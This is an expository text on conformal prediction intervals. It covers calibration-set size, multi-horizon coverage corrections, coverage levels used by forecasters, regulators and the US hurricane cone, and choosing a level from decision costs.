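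The main drawback of localizing, as Min, Peng and Zou (2026) explain in *Enhanced localized conformal prediction with imperfect auxiliary information*, is that the threshold depends on a handful of errors where few past cases resemble the new one. The interval is therefore unreliable in just the conditions that prompted the user to localize. A setting called the bandwidth determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. In an example with 100 calibration cases, intervals with a narrow bandwidth followed changes in the spread of the outcomes but were erratic where data were sparse. A wide bandwidth made the intervals steadier but less responsive to those changes.

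Min and colleagues suggest borrowing cases from a related source, such as an earlier study, and reweighting them to allow for differences between that source's population and the user's. The borrowed cases help estimate how large errors tend to be near the new case, but only the user's own cases set the final threshold. Marginal coverage therefore holds even if the borrowed data are misleading. In their simulations, the method improved coverage in particular regions and narrowed the intervals.

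Other researchers have kept a formal guarantee by relaxing its terms. Hore and Barber developed a randomized version of localized prediction with some guarantees when the mix of features changes. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several more approaches, including one by Zhang and Candès that assumes the scores come from a mixture of distributions. The adaptive scores in the previous section, such as those from quantile regression, can also even out coverage, but split conformal prediction still guarantees only marginal coverage when it uses them.

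Separate calibration is the best starting point for most users. It guarantees coverage for each group in samples of any size, and to use it, users must name the conditions in which a miss would matter. Localized methods are more suitable when difficulty changes gradually and past cases are plentiful throughout the range.

### Coverage with one calibration set

The stated level is also an average over calibration sets, but a user normally has only one. *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions* (Gibbs and Candès, 2025) gives the examples of a hospital that uses one set of past records to make predictions for many new patients, and an insurer that sets many customers' rates from one model of past claims. If the calibration cases happen to have unusually small errors, the threshold will be too low, and every later interval will be too narrow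 until someone recalibrates.

For split conformal prediction, the distribution of the resulting coverage has an exact form. Suppose that the cases are independent and identically distributed and that the scores are continuous, so that ties do not occur. Replace each calibration score by the share of all possible cases that would score lower. These shares behave like n random draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The share belonging to the threshold is the kth smallest of the draws, and it equals the coverage of the interval. The kth smallest of n uniform draws follows a Beta distribution, so

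coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

Its mean is k/(n + 1), the figure from the previous section. Its variance is k(n + 1 − k)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)), or roughly alpha(1 − alpha)/n. The table gives the results for a 90% interval.

| Calibration cases | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 77.4% to 98.1% | 20% |
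| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 84.8% to 94.5% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 88.4% to 91.5% | under 0.01% |

A manager with 19 calibration weeks has a one-in-five chance of getting a "90%" interval that covers less than 85% of weeks. Halving the standard deviation of the coverage takes about four times as many cases. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 cases enough for most purposes, because coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%.

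Even with 1,000 cases, nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage below 90%, although the shortfall is usually small. Users who need more assurance can use a larger score as the threshold. For a 90% chance that coverage is at least 90%, they can use the 913th of 1,000 ranked scores instead of the 901st, or the 95th of 100 instead of the 91st. This assurance requires at least 22 calibration cases. With 19, even the largest score is too low. Vovk connects this kind of guarantee with the classical theory of tolerance regions.

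Vovk also gives a simpler rule. To limit the chance of falling short to delta, the user replaces alpha with

alpha − sqrt(ln(1/delta)/(2n)).

The rule is stricter than necessary. With 1,000 cases and a delta of 0.1, it requires a 93.4% interval, whereas the exact calculation requires about 91.2%.

Separate calibration increases this variation because each group has fewer cases. If 1,000 calibration days include 200 stormy ones, the standard deviation of coverage on stormy days is 2.1 points, compared with 0.9 points for an interval calibrated on all 1,000 days.

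These results require independent cases, not just exchangeable ones, and they do not automatically apply to full conformal prediction, which refits the forecaster for each candidate value. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which full conformal prediction covers no new cases with almost one in ten calibration sets and nearly all new cases with the rest, so its average coverage is still 90%. Ordinary scores are much less likely to behave this way. Gibbs and Candès (2025) showed that, for a broad class of regularized linear regressions, the coverage of full conformal prediction approaches the stated level as the amount of data and the number of features grow together.

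### The smallest calibration set for each level

An interval is finite only if the required rank k is no larger than n. This means that (n + 1)(1 − alpha) can be at most n, which gives

n ≥ 1/alpha − 1.

At this minimum size, the threshold is the largest calibration error. The table shows the minimum for each coverage level and what users can expect with a calibration set of that size. The last column shows how many errors exceed the threshold in a larger calibration set of 999 cases.

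| Coverage level | Smallest calibration set | With the smallest set, 1 user in 20 gets coverage below | Errors above the threshold, out of 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 47% | 199 |
| 90% | 9 | 72% | 99 |
| 95% | 19 | 85% | 49 |
| 99% | 99 | 97% | 9 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 99.7% | 0 |

An interval built from the minimum number of cases is finite but not dependable. With 99 cases, a 99% interval has about one chance in 20 of missing more than 3% of outcomes, three times the stated 1%. Its width also depends only on the largest error, which may come from a strike or a typing mistake. If alpha is split between the two tails, the minimum rises to 2/alpha − 1 cases, or 39 for a 95% interval.

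The threshold for a high coverage level depends on a few extreme errors even in larger samples. Out of 999 errors, 99 lie above the threshold for a 90% interval, but only nine lie above the threshold for a 99% interval. Changing one or two of the 99 does not move the 90% threshold. Large errors tend to be far apart, so a small change in the ranking can move the 99% threshold a long way. Getting at least ten errors above the threshold requires 109 cases at 90%, 219 at 95% and 1,099 at 99%. With 1,099 cases, the true miss rate of a 99% interval has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points around its 1% target.

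For weekly forecasts, 99 cases take almost two years to collect, and 999 take more than 19. By then the business may have different products and customers, so the cases are unlikely to be exchangeable. Pooling errors from similar products can increase the number of cases, but errors with a common cause, such as a national holiday, are not independent. The alternative is to assume a shape for the distribution of large errors and extrapolate. That gives a finite interval at any level, but it brings back the kind of assumption that conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

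### One period or the whole path

Suppose that the manager forecasts demand for each of the next twelve weeks and gives each week its own 90% interval. Each interval has at least a 90% chance of holding. If misses in different weeks are independent and each interval has exactly 90% coverage, the chance that all twelve hold is

0.9^12 = 28%.

A twelve-week forecast has 1.2 misses on average. Real forecast errors are seldom independent, since a forecast that is too low in week 5 is often too low in week 6. Misses therefore tend to occur together, which raises the chance of a path with no misses. That chance can be anywhere from zero, if every path has at least one miss and the misses are spread evenly across the weeks, to 90%, if a miss in one week always comes with misses in all the others.

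Time series software often works in this pointwise way. In *conformalForecast*, Wang and Girolimetto (2026) describe an R package that calibrates each horizon separately. They warn that neither marginal coverage nor long-run coverage (the share of outcomes covered over a long sequence) implies that the whole path will stay inside its intervals. They also note that longer horizons have shorter error histories. For example, a manager who issued the first of these weekly forecasts 30 weeks ago now has 30 known errors at one week ahead but only 19 at twelve weeks ahead.

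#### Dividing alpha between the horizons

The simplest way to cover the whole path is the Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of horizons, H. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the chances of a miss at each horizon, so if each interval has at most an alpha/H chance of missing, the chance of a miss anywhere on the path is at most alpha. This holds regardless of how the errors at different horizons depend on one another.

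For twelve weeks and an alpha of 0.1, each interval may miss 0.1/12, or 0.83%, of the time, so the manager needs twelve 99.17% intervals. If errors are normally distributed, these are about 60% wider than 90% intervals. A finite interval needs at least H/alpha − 1 = 119 calibration cases at each horizon. *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments* (2022) sets the minimum at 120, but with 119 cases the usual rank formula gives k = 119, so the largest error at each horizon is its threshold and the interval is finite.

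The Šidák correction is slightly less strict, allowing each interval a miss rate of 1 − (1 − alpha)^(1/H), or 0.87% in this example, but it assumes that the errors are independent. *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (2025) tries both corrections on joint intervals for the angle and length of an instrument's movement. For the warehouse, the Šidák correction would only lower the minimum from 119 cases to 114 and make normal intervals less than 1% narrower.

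#### Whole series as calibration cases

The calibration cases for a path guarantee have to be whole paths. In 2021, Stankeviciute and colleagues proposed treating each series in a collection of separate series, such as the records of many patients, as one case. Observations within a series can depend on each other in any way, as long as the series are exchangeable. They then calibrated each horizon across the series with the Bonferroni correction, according to the survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022).

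*EMForecaster* (2025) presents the same rule for wireless networks, taking the score of rank ceil((n + 1)(1 − alpha/H)) at each horizon. It restricts the rule to forecasters that predict all horizons at once instead of feeding each prediction into the next. The Bonferroni argument holds without this restriction, since it only involves adding up the chances of a miss. Sabashvili applies the same correction to monthly sales, with a separate time-series model for each series.

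A manager with one warehouse has only one long series. Reaching the Bonferroni minimum of 119 separate twelve-week blocks would require 119 × 12 = 1,428 weeks of data, or more than 27 years. Overlapping blocks would give more cases, but they would not be exchangeable because neighbouring blocks would share most of their weeks.

Giving each path a single score reduces the number of calibration paths needed. The manager can divide the absolute error at each horizon by its typical size there, estimated from the fitting set, and use the largest of the twelve results as the path's score. If the threshold for this score is 2.3, the interval at each horizon extends 2.3 typical errors either side of the forecast. All twelve outcomes lie inside their intervals exactly when the largest scaled error is no more than 2.3. Because each path has only one score, the manager doesn't have to divide alpha among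 the horizons, and nine paths are enough for finite 90% intervals. Nine blocks take 108 weeks, about two years, though with so few cases the coverage would vary widely from one calibration set to another.

#### Copula methods

A copula is a function that describes how several quantities vary together, separately from how each varies on its own. For forecast errors, it gives the probability that the errors at all horizons stay below chosen quantiles together. The Bonferroni correction uses the lowest value this probability could have, and the Šidák correction uses the value it would have if the errors were independent. A copula method estimates the probability from past paths and chooses the quantiles so that it is 90%. If errors at neighbouring horizons move together, the intervals can be narrower than under Bonferroni.

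Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, proved that their method has a finite-sample coverage guarantee and reported more efficient intervals than earlier methods on four datasets. The method still needs enough whole paths to estimate how the errors depend on one another.

#### Which event matters to the user

Pointwise intervals suit a manager who places a new order each week. A miss in week 3 affects that week's stock, and the next order can correct for it. The manager needs to know how often each order will be adequate, and requiring all twelve intervals to hold at once would mean carrying much more stock than necessary.

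Whole-path intervals are for users who fail if they have even one bad period. For example, a water company may have to keep a reservoir above a minimum level throughout a dry season, and a small firm may go bankrupt if its cash runs out in any month.

Some decisions depend on neither event. A manager who signs a contract for twelve weeks' supply, and can store unused stock between weeks, mainly needs a range for total demand. The sum of the twelve weekly upper limits would usually be too high, because some weeks fall below forecast while others exceed it. It is better to calculate the error in the twelve-week total for each past forecast and calibrate one interval on those errors.

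## Coverage levels in common use

Common coverage levels range from about 50% to 99.5%, depending on the field. Conformal prediction researchers mostly report 90% or 95% intervals. The US Federal Reserve publishes ranges with about 70% coverage around its economic projections, and EU law requires insurers to hold enough capital for all but the worst year in 200, a level of 99.5%. The main US hurricane map uses a level of two-thirds, according to the National Hurricane Center's update for the season (2026).

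The table also includes the M4 and M5 competitions, in which teams forecast the same large collections of time series, and the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation.

| User | Coverage level | Outcome | Main reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal papers and software | mostly 90% or 95% | any | convention |
| Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook | 80% and 95% | any time series | convention |
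| M4 competition | 95% | 100,000 time series | convention |
| M5 competition | 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% | daily sales at Walmart | to test both the middle and the tails |
| Federal Reserve | about 70% | growth, unemployment, inflation | typical size of past errors |
| National Hurricane Center, main cone | 67% | position of a storm's center | compromise between too narrow and too broad |
| National Hurricane Center, experimental cone | 90% | position of a storm's center | to include more of the risk |
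| National Hurricane Center, flooding map | 90%, upper limit only | depth of storm surge | reasonable worst case |
| Basel Committee | 99%, later 97.5% with a different measure, losses only | trading losses | protection against rare losses |
| EU insurance rules (Solvency II) | 99.5%, losses only | an insurer's capital after one year | ruin at most once in 200 cases |

Coverage levels for one-sided and two-sided intervals are not directly comparable. If a two-sided 95% interval splits its misses equally, the outcome exceeds the upper end 2.5% of the time, so that end is also a one-sided 97.5% limit. Likewise, the insurers' 99.5% limit corresponds to one end of a 99% interval, and the flooding map's 90% limit corresponds to the upper end of an 80% interval.

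### Conformal papers and software

Angelopoulos and Bates let the user choose alpha and use 90% coverage as their running example. Das and colleagues also used 90% when they compared ways of splitting the data. The 2002 study of Boston house values and the 2025 study of brain volumes both reported results at 90%, 95% and 99%.

Few applications use coverage levels below 80% or above 99%. Above 99%, the main obstacle is data, since a 99.9% interval needs at least 999 calibration cases. Below 80%, intervals miss more than one outcome in five, which is too often for most planning.

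Software defaults differ within this range. MAPIE's current regression tools default to 90%, while crepes, another Python package for conformal prediction, defaults to 95%. For the warehouse's 19 past errors, the 90% interval has a half-width of 47 units and the 95% interval has a half-width of 70. A manager who accepted the default and stocked up to the top of the interval would therefore hold 23 more units with crepes than with MAPIE, without having decided how much risk of running out to accept.

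A shared coverage level is useful in research because readers can compare the widths of two methods' intervals only if both have the same level. A new paper that reports 90% intervals is easy to compare with older papers that do the same. This is a reason to use 90% in a benchmark, but not when deciding how much stock a warehouse should hold.

The 95% level comes from significance testing and predates conformal prediction. In 1925 the statistician Ronald Fisher called it convenient to treat a deviation as significant if chance would produce one at least as large only one time in 20. For a normal distribution, that limit is 1.96 standard deviations, or nearly 2. Fisher was judging whether experiments showed an effect, and the consequences of a mistake there have little in common with those of a mistake in a sales forecast.

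### Economic forecasts and forecasting competitions

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos usually calculate 80% and 95% intervals, though any percentage is possible. Hyndman's forecasting package for R returns both by default.

Readers can learn more about how rare large errors are from two intervals with different coverage levels than from one. With normally distributed errors, a 95% interval is about 53% wider than an 80% interval. The warehouse's 95% interval is 126% wider than its 80% interval (140 units against 62), so the manager can see that a few weeks had much larger forecast errors than the rest.

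The M4 forecasting competition, held in 2018, scored only 95% intervals. M5, held two years later, required nine quantiles of each sales series, which give the median and the ends of the 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals, so a team could no longer do well by getting only one level right. The 50% and 67% intervals describe ordinary days, and the 95% and 99% intervals describe the risk of extremely high or low sales.

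The Federal Reserve bases the width of its forecast ranges on the typical size of past errors, which its staff measure as the root mean squared error of government and private forecasts over the previous 20 years. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. If errors are normally distributed and forecasts are not consistently too high or too low, a range that extends one root mean squared error either side of the projection contains the outcome 68% of the time. The Federal Reserve describes this as a probability of about 70%.

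The modest 70% level also suits the amount of data. A forecast made once a year, at the same time and equally far ahead, provides about 20 errors in 20 years. With 20 calibration cases, the half-width of a conformal 95% interval would be the largest error, while that of a 70% interval would be the 15th smallest.

### The case for 50% intervals

In 1996 the econometrician Clive Granger proposed that forecasters publish 50% intervals instead of 95% ones. He argued that the ends of a 95% interval depend heavily on outliers and on assumptions about the tails of the distribution, where there are few observations to check them. The middle half of the distribution is easier to estimate, so a 50% interval is more likely to achieve its stated coverage. Much of the background came from a 1993 review in which the statistician Chris Chatfield explained why intervals from standard formulas are usually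 too narrow.

Part of Granger's argument doesn't apply to conformal prediction, which assumes no particular shape for the tails, but the shortage of observations is still a problem. With 100 independent calibration cases, the true miss rate of a 50% interval has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of the stated rate. For a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 2 points, which is more than two-fifths of the stated 5%. Users therefore know the miss rate of the 50% interval much more precisely, relative to its size.

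Narrow intervals are also easier to use in discussion. If errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval is 2.9 times as wide as a 50% interval. A range for economic growth that runs from a deep recession to a boom is of little use to a finance minister.

The objection to a 50% interval is that planners often need the tails. The warehouse's 50% interval for next week runs from 188 to 212. If misses fall equally on both sides, a manager who stocks 212 units will run out in about one week in four. Stocking 270, the top of the 95% interval, would reduce that to about one week in 40. The estimate of 270 is less reliable than that of 212, but it concerns the event the manager is trying to avoid. Chatfield also saw the drawback of an interval that the outcome misses half the time.

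A forecaster who doesn't know how readers will use the forecast can publish both levels. A 50% interval alone suits readers who want a sense of the likely range and lose little when the outcome falls outside it.

### Banks and insurers

Financial regulators use high coverage levels because they focus on losses that could ruin a firm. They also use one-sided limits because an unexpectedly large profit does not threaten a bank's depositors.

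The Basel Committee's 1996 rules required banks to calculate 99% value at risk over ten days, which is the loss that a bank should exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. Value at risk does not depend on the size of losses beyond it. Two portfolios can both have a value at risk of $10 million even if losses in the worst 1% of periods average $11 million for one and $100 million for the other.

The Committee's later rules replaced 99% value at risk with 97.5% expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Despite the lower percentage, the new standard is about as strict for normally distributed losses: 99% value at risk is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. When extreme losses are more common than in a normal distribution, expected shortfall is usually the larger of the two. Banks still test their models by counting losses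 that exceed value at risk, a procedure called backtesting that a later section covers.

The EU's Solvency II directive sets an insurer's required capital at the 99.5% value at risk over one year. Its preamble explains that this level is meant to limit ruin to no more than once in 200 cases. Calibrating that limit directly on annual results would take at least 199 years of exchangeable data, so insurers have to assume a shape for the distribution of losses or simulate them. The 99.5% depends on those assumptions in a way that the 90% of a conformal interval does not.

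### The hurricane cone

The cone is the shaded area on US weather maps that shows where the center of a tropical storm will probably go over the next five days. The National Hurricane Center introduced it in 2002. It is a good case to study because the agency publishes its method, researchers have tested how the public reads the map, and in 2026 the agency began trying out a different coverage level.

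The National Hurricane Center issues a new official track forecast every six hours. The cone on its map is the area swept out by imaginary circles around the storm's forecast positions at 12 hours, 24 hours and so on up to 120 hours. According to *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* (2026), each circle is just large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors over a five-year period.

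The agency's method is close to split conformal prediction with an alpha of one-third. The nonconformity score is the distance between the forecast and actual positions. The calibration set is the last five years of forecasts, with a separate list of errors for each horizon, and the threshold is the circle's radius. The agency uses the plain percentile without the n + 1 correction, but the correction would make hardly any difference. With 300 past errors, for example, the plain rule would take the 200th smallest and the conformal rule the 201st.

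Exchangeability is a bigger problem. Successive forecasts for one storm tend to err in the same direction, so 300 errors contain less information than 300 independent cases would. Conditions also differ between years. In *Forecast Verification*, the National Hurricane Center (2026) explains that errors are relatively small in years when most storms travel in the steady low-latitude trade winds, and can be larger when more storms enter the westerly winds further north, as may happen in El Niño years. The agency uses five years of errors to smooth out these differences, so the cone's coverage in any single season can be higher or lower than two-thirds.

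#### The 2026 circles

The table gives the radii in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). The 2025 figures follow from the changes the agency lists.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, 2025 | Atlantic, 2026 | Eastern and central North Pacific, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| 24 | 39 | 39 | 37 |
| 36 | 52 | 49 | 48 |
| 48 | 67 | 62 | 56 |
| 60 | 82 | 77 | 66 |
| 72 | 100 | 95 | 78 |
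| 96 | 142 | 134 | 106 |
| 120 | 213 | 200 | 138 |

The Atlantic cone became smaller in 2026 because forecast errors were smaller in 2021–2025 than in 2020–2024. Its coverage level did not change. At five days, the Atlantic circle is 400 nautical miles (about 740 kilometres) across, and the Pacific circle is 31% narrower at the same coverage level.

Every storm in the same ocean basin gets the same circles for the whole season, however predictable its track is, so the two-thirds is marginal coverage. Coverage may be far above two-thirds for a storm in steady winds and far below it for one between two weather systems. Eastern Research Group's *Support for the Cone of Uncertainty Social and Behavioral Science Research Project* (2020), a study for the US National Weather Service, includes interviews with 12 representatives of foreign weather services, who were enthusiastic about a cone that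 would widen or narrow with confidence in the particular forecast. The conformal equivalent is a score that divides each error by its predicted size.

The level applies to each circle separately, so the chance that the storm is inside its circle at all eight forecast times is at most about two-thirds, and probably lower. But a storm can leave a circle without leaving the cone. If it follows the forecast track half a day late, its center may be outside the 72-hour circle at 72 hours but still in the shaded area. This helps explain why *Coning In*, a Scientific American article about an earlier version of the cone, put the chance of the center staying inside the cone for all five days at 60% to 70%.

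#### Why two-thirds

At first the radius of each circle was the average error over the previous ten years, and nobody had to choose a coverage level. James Franklin, a forecaster at the agency, estimated that this cone contained the path of the storm's center about two-thirds of the time (reported in Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007, *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida*).

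The agency switched to the present rule in 2007. Masters (2007), in *National Hurricane Conference news*, reported that the new cone would be about the same size as the old one up to 72 hours ahead and 15 to 25 miles wider after that. The agency most likely chose two-thirds because it kept the map looking much as it had before. But the change also replaced an accidental coverage level with a stated one that applied equally at every horizon.

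The agency has kept the level since then as a compromise between a cone that is too narrow and one that is too broad, according to *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season* (Henson, 2026). A much wider cone would include more people year after year, and they might stop paying attention because the storms often wouldn't seriously affect them. If forecast errors were normally distributed and equally large in all directions, going from 67% to 90% would lengthen each circle's radius by about 45% and double its area. The five-day Atlantic radius would grow from 200 to about 290 nautical miles.

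#### How the public reads the cone

A level of two-thirds means that the storm's center should be outside a given circle one time in three, but many people don't read the map that way. In a 2019 online survey of 2,847 Florida residents, 48% thought the cone showed all possible paths of the center, and 48% thought the forecast ruled out damage outside the cone (Evans, Broad and colleagues, 2021, *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty"*). Only 18% answered all four true-or-false questions about the cone correctly.

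Random guessing would produce 50% wrong answers to each true-or-false question, so the survey can't separate people who firmly believed in the edge of the cone from people who had no idea. The map did not show its coverage level. The respondents were also younger and better educated than Floridians in general. This may make public understanding look worse than it is, because older respondents gave more correct answers and better-educated ones gave fewer on some questions.

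Eastern Research Group reviewed 56 earlier works and found other misreadings of the cone. People took it for the area of damage, thought its widening meant the storm was growing, or focused on the line down the middle. A higher coverage level would not correct any of these mistakes, because the cone describes only the position of the storm's center.

Hurricanes can cause major damage outside the forecast cone, as Ian did in 2022. Henson writes that the official track pointed to the Tampa Bay area less than 36 hours before Ian came ashore near Fort Myers, towards the right-hand side of the cone. The storm surge caused major flooding as far south as Naples, well outside the cone. At least 161 people died in the hurricane.

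#### The experimental 90% cone

In May 2026 the National Hurricane Center began issuing a second forecast cone alongside its main one and invited comments until 30 November. The second cone uses ellipses instead of circles and a level of 90% (*Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic*, 2026).

The ellipses separate two kinds of error. The along-track error is how far the storm is ahead of or behind its forecast position, and the cross-track error is how far it is to the left or right. A circle uses the same radius for both. Four or five days ahead, most of the error is along the track, so a circle is too wide across the track and too short along it. Robbie Berg, who coordinates warnings at the agency, told Henson that moving to 90% therefore makes the cone longer without making it much wider.

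In *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics* (2026), the National Weather Service says the aim is to give a more accurate picture of track errors. Berg's reasons for the level itself are that the public was surprised when hurricanes left the cone and that other products from the agency already used 90%. The agency's flooding map, for example, shows the water depth that the surge has a 10% chance of exceeding at each location.

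It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the ellipses reach 90% coverage. The agency bases their axes on the 90th percentiles of the along-track and cross-track errors. If it uses those percentiles as the half-lengths of the axes, the joint coverage is below 90%, because a storm can miss the ellipse in either direction. With independent, normally distributed errors, such an ellipse would contain the storm's center only about 74% of the time, and its axes would need to be about 30% longer to reach 90%.

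This would also affect the claim that a 90% cone is only slightly wider. Even if errors were equally large in both directions, so that ellipses had no advantage, semi-axes at the separate 90th percentiles would be only 11% longer than the radius of a two-thirds circle. The agency may make an adjustment that its short descriptions don't mention, and it could check the coverage by counting how many past positions fall inside the ellipses.

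Conformal prediction avoids the problem by giving each forecast a single score. The forecaster divides the along-track and cross-track errors by their typical sizes, squares and adds the results, and takes the square root. The 90% threshold for that score defines an ellipse with 90% joint coverage.

### Habit and purpose

A forecast's purpose usually determines whether its users need the middle of the distribution or the tails, and whether both sides matter. Insurance regulators want to keep insurers solvent, so they set a one-sided limit far into the tail. People preparing for a flood need a bad but plausible case, which the flooding map shows. The Federal Reserve wants to show how large forecast errors normally are, so a range with about 70% coverage is enough.

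Habit has more influence on the exact number. EU lawmakers explained why ruin should be rare, but their reasons would support one case in 150 or 250 as well as one in 200. The hurricane cone's two-thirds coverage probably comes from an older rule based on average errors, and researchers still use 95% partly because Fisher found it convenient a century ago. Users can therefore rely on custom to find the right part of the range, but choosing between 90% and 95% for a particular warehouse requires an estimate of what each miss and each extra unit of width would cost.

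## Choosing a level from the costs of the decision

The best coverage level is the one at which widening the interval slightly would add as much cost as it would save by preventing misses. The calculation depends on whether a miss costs more the further the outcome falls outside the interval, and on whether misses above and below the interval both matter.

### When a larger miss costs more

Suppose a factory buys gas under a contract that lets it use any amount between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. The factory pays a fee of w for each unit of width, whether or not it needs the flexibility. It also pays a penalty of c for each unit by which its consumption Y falls outside the limits. Its total cost is

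w × (U − L) + c × (units outside the limits).

Raising U by one small unit adds w to the cost. It saves c if consumption is above U and nothing otherwise, so the expected saving is c × P(Y > U). The factory should keep raising U until this saving has fallen to w, which happens when

P(Y > U) = w/c.

The same argument applies to L. Each tail should therefore hold a probability of w/c, which gives

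alpha = 2w/c.

If the penalty per unit outside the interval is 4 times the fee per unit of width, the best level is 50%. The best level rises to 80% at a ratio of 10, 90% at 20, 95% at 40 and 99% at 200. At a ratio of 2 or less, flexibility isn't worth buying. A user who adopts 95% out of habit is acting as if the penalty were 40 times the fee.

The formula does not include the forecaster's accuracy. A more accurate forecaster makes the 90% interval narrower, but 90% remains the right level as long as the ratio is 20.

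The table illustrates the rule with the warehouse's 19 past errors. It shows each interval's average weekly cost over those weeks, assuming a unit of width costs $1.

| Cost of a unit outside | Level from the formula | 50% interval | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 50% | $61 | $75 | $99 | $140 |
| $10 | 80% | $116 | $95 | $106 | $140 |
| $20 | 90% | $208 | $127 | $118 | $140 |
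| $40 | 95% | $392 | $193 | $142 | $140 |

In every row, the interval at the formula's level has the lowest cost of the four. Costs in future weeks would probably be somewhat higher, because the thresholds were fitted to these same weeks.

A rough estimate of the ratio is usually enough. Suppose errors are normally distributed and the true ratio is 20, so the best level is 90%. A user who misjudges the ratio by a factor of two will choose either 80%, which raises the cost by 8%, or 95%, which raises it by 4%. Larger mistakes raise it more, by 26% for a 99% interval and 77% for a 50% interval.

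If the penalties on the two sides differ, the tail probabilities should differ too. With a fee of $1, a penalty of $20 for outcomes above the interval and a penalty of $5 for outcomes below it, the upper tail should hold 5% and the lower tail 20%. The result is a 75% interval that extends further into the upper tail than the lower one. The user can build it from signed errors, as described earlier, by giving each side its own share of alpha.

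### The Winkler score

Setting w to 1 and c to 2/alpha turns the factory's cost into the Winkler score, which Robert Winkler, a specialist in decision analysis, proposed in 1972:

score = width + (2/alpha) × (units outside the interval).

Lower scores are better. For the warehouse's 90% interval of 153 to 247, the penalty is 20 for each unit of demand outside the interval. Demand of 240 gives a score of 94, which is the interval's width, and demand of 250 gives 94 + 20 × 3 = 154.

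The expected score is lowest when each tail holds alpha/2 of the probability, so forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by reporting a narrower or wider interval than the one they believe in. This makes the score good for comparing methods at the same level, and Sabashvili uses it to rank methods that all aim for 90%.

Users can't choose alpha by comparing scores at different levels, because the penalty changes with the level. Suppose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and each interval is ideal for its level. The expected score is 25.4 at 50%, 35.1 at 80%, 41.3 at 90%, 46.8 at 95% and 57.8 at 99%. A user who picked the lowest score would always choose the lowest coverage level on offer. To compare levels, the user has to hold the penalty fixed at the real cost of a miss, as in each row of the warehouse table.

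### When only one side matters

A manager ordering stock for next week needs a single number, not a range. Suppose the product is perishable, and the warehouse loses $6 for each unit it is short and $2 for each unit left over. Let F be the probability that demand is no higher than the order. One more unit then loses $2 with probability F and saves $6 with probability 1 − F. The two balance when

2F = 6(1 − F), so F = 6/(6 + 2) = 75%.

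The manager should therefore order the 75% quantile of demand. In general, the right quantile is the cost of being one unit short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of having one unit left over. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a newspaper seller who must decide each morning how many copies to buy.

With 19 calibration weeks, the manager takes the 15th smallest signed error, because ceil(20 × 0.75) = 15. If demand exceeded the forecast in all five holiday weeks, as in the earlier example, this error is 26, so the manager should order 226 units.

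The 75% quantile is the upper end of a two-sided 50% interval. A manager who stocks up to the top of a 90% interval orders the 95% quantile, which is right only if a unit short costs 19 times as much as a unit left over. Suppose demand is normally distributed around a forecast of 200, with a standard deviation of 30. If a unit short costs $6 and a unit left over costs $2, ordering the 75% quantile, about 220 units, costs $76 a week on average. Ordering the top of the 90% interval, about 249 units, costs $104, more than the $96 it would cost to ignore the uncertainty and order 200.

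The level rises if leftover stock keeps its value. If storing an unsold unit until the following week costs only 25 cents, the right quantile is 6/6.25, or 96%.

### When every miss costs the same

Sometimes a miss costs the same amount regardless of its size. Suppose a repair company gives each customer a time window for the technician's arrival. Each extra minute in the window costs the company w in lost bookings, and each arrival outside the window costs a fixed K in compensation.

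Extending one end of the window by a small amount d costs w × d. It prevents a miss only if the technician arrives in the added strip of time. The probability of that is f × d, where f is the probability density of arrivals at that end, so the expected saving is K × f × d. The company should widen the window until

f = w/K

at each end. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 minutes and w is $1, compensation of $100 justifies a window of about 17 minutes either side of the forecast, which has about 90% coverage. Compensation of $1,000 justifies about 27 minutes either side and 99.3% coverage. A tenfold increase in the cost of a miss therefore makes the window only 63% wider.

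Here the best level does depend on the forecaster's accuracy. With compensation of $100, it is about 96% if the standard deviation is 5 minutes, but only 76% if it is 20 minutes. When forecasts are poor, each extra point of coverage widens the interval more, so accepting more misses lowers the total cost. A user with a fixed cost per miss may therefore want a lower level for distant horizons than for near ones.

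Users can choose a level directly from the calibration errors, without estimating the density. Suppose that a miss costs the warehouse $500 and a unit of width costs $1. Moving the threshold up one place in the list of 19 errors lowers the miss rate by 1/20, which saves $25 a week on average. Moving it from 38 to 47 adds 18 units of width, which cost $18, so the change is worthwhile. Moving it from 47 to 70 adds 46 units, which cost more than the $25 saved, so the manager should stop at the 90% interval. Choosing the level from the calibration errors weakens the coverage guarantee, a problem the next section covers.

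### Turning a level into a number of misses

The people who will have to deal with the misses may find a count easier to judge than a percentage.

| Coverage level | Daily forecast: misses a year | Hourly forecast: misses a year | Weekly forecasts for 500 products: misses a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73 | 1,752 | 100 |
| 90% | about 36 | 876 | 50 |
| 95% | about 18 | 438 | 25 |
| 99% | about 4 | about 88 | 5 |

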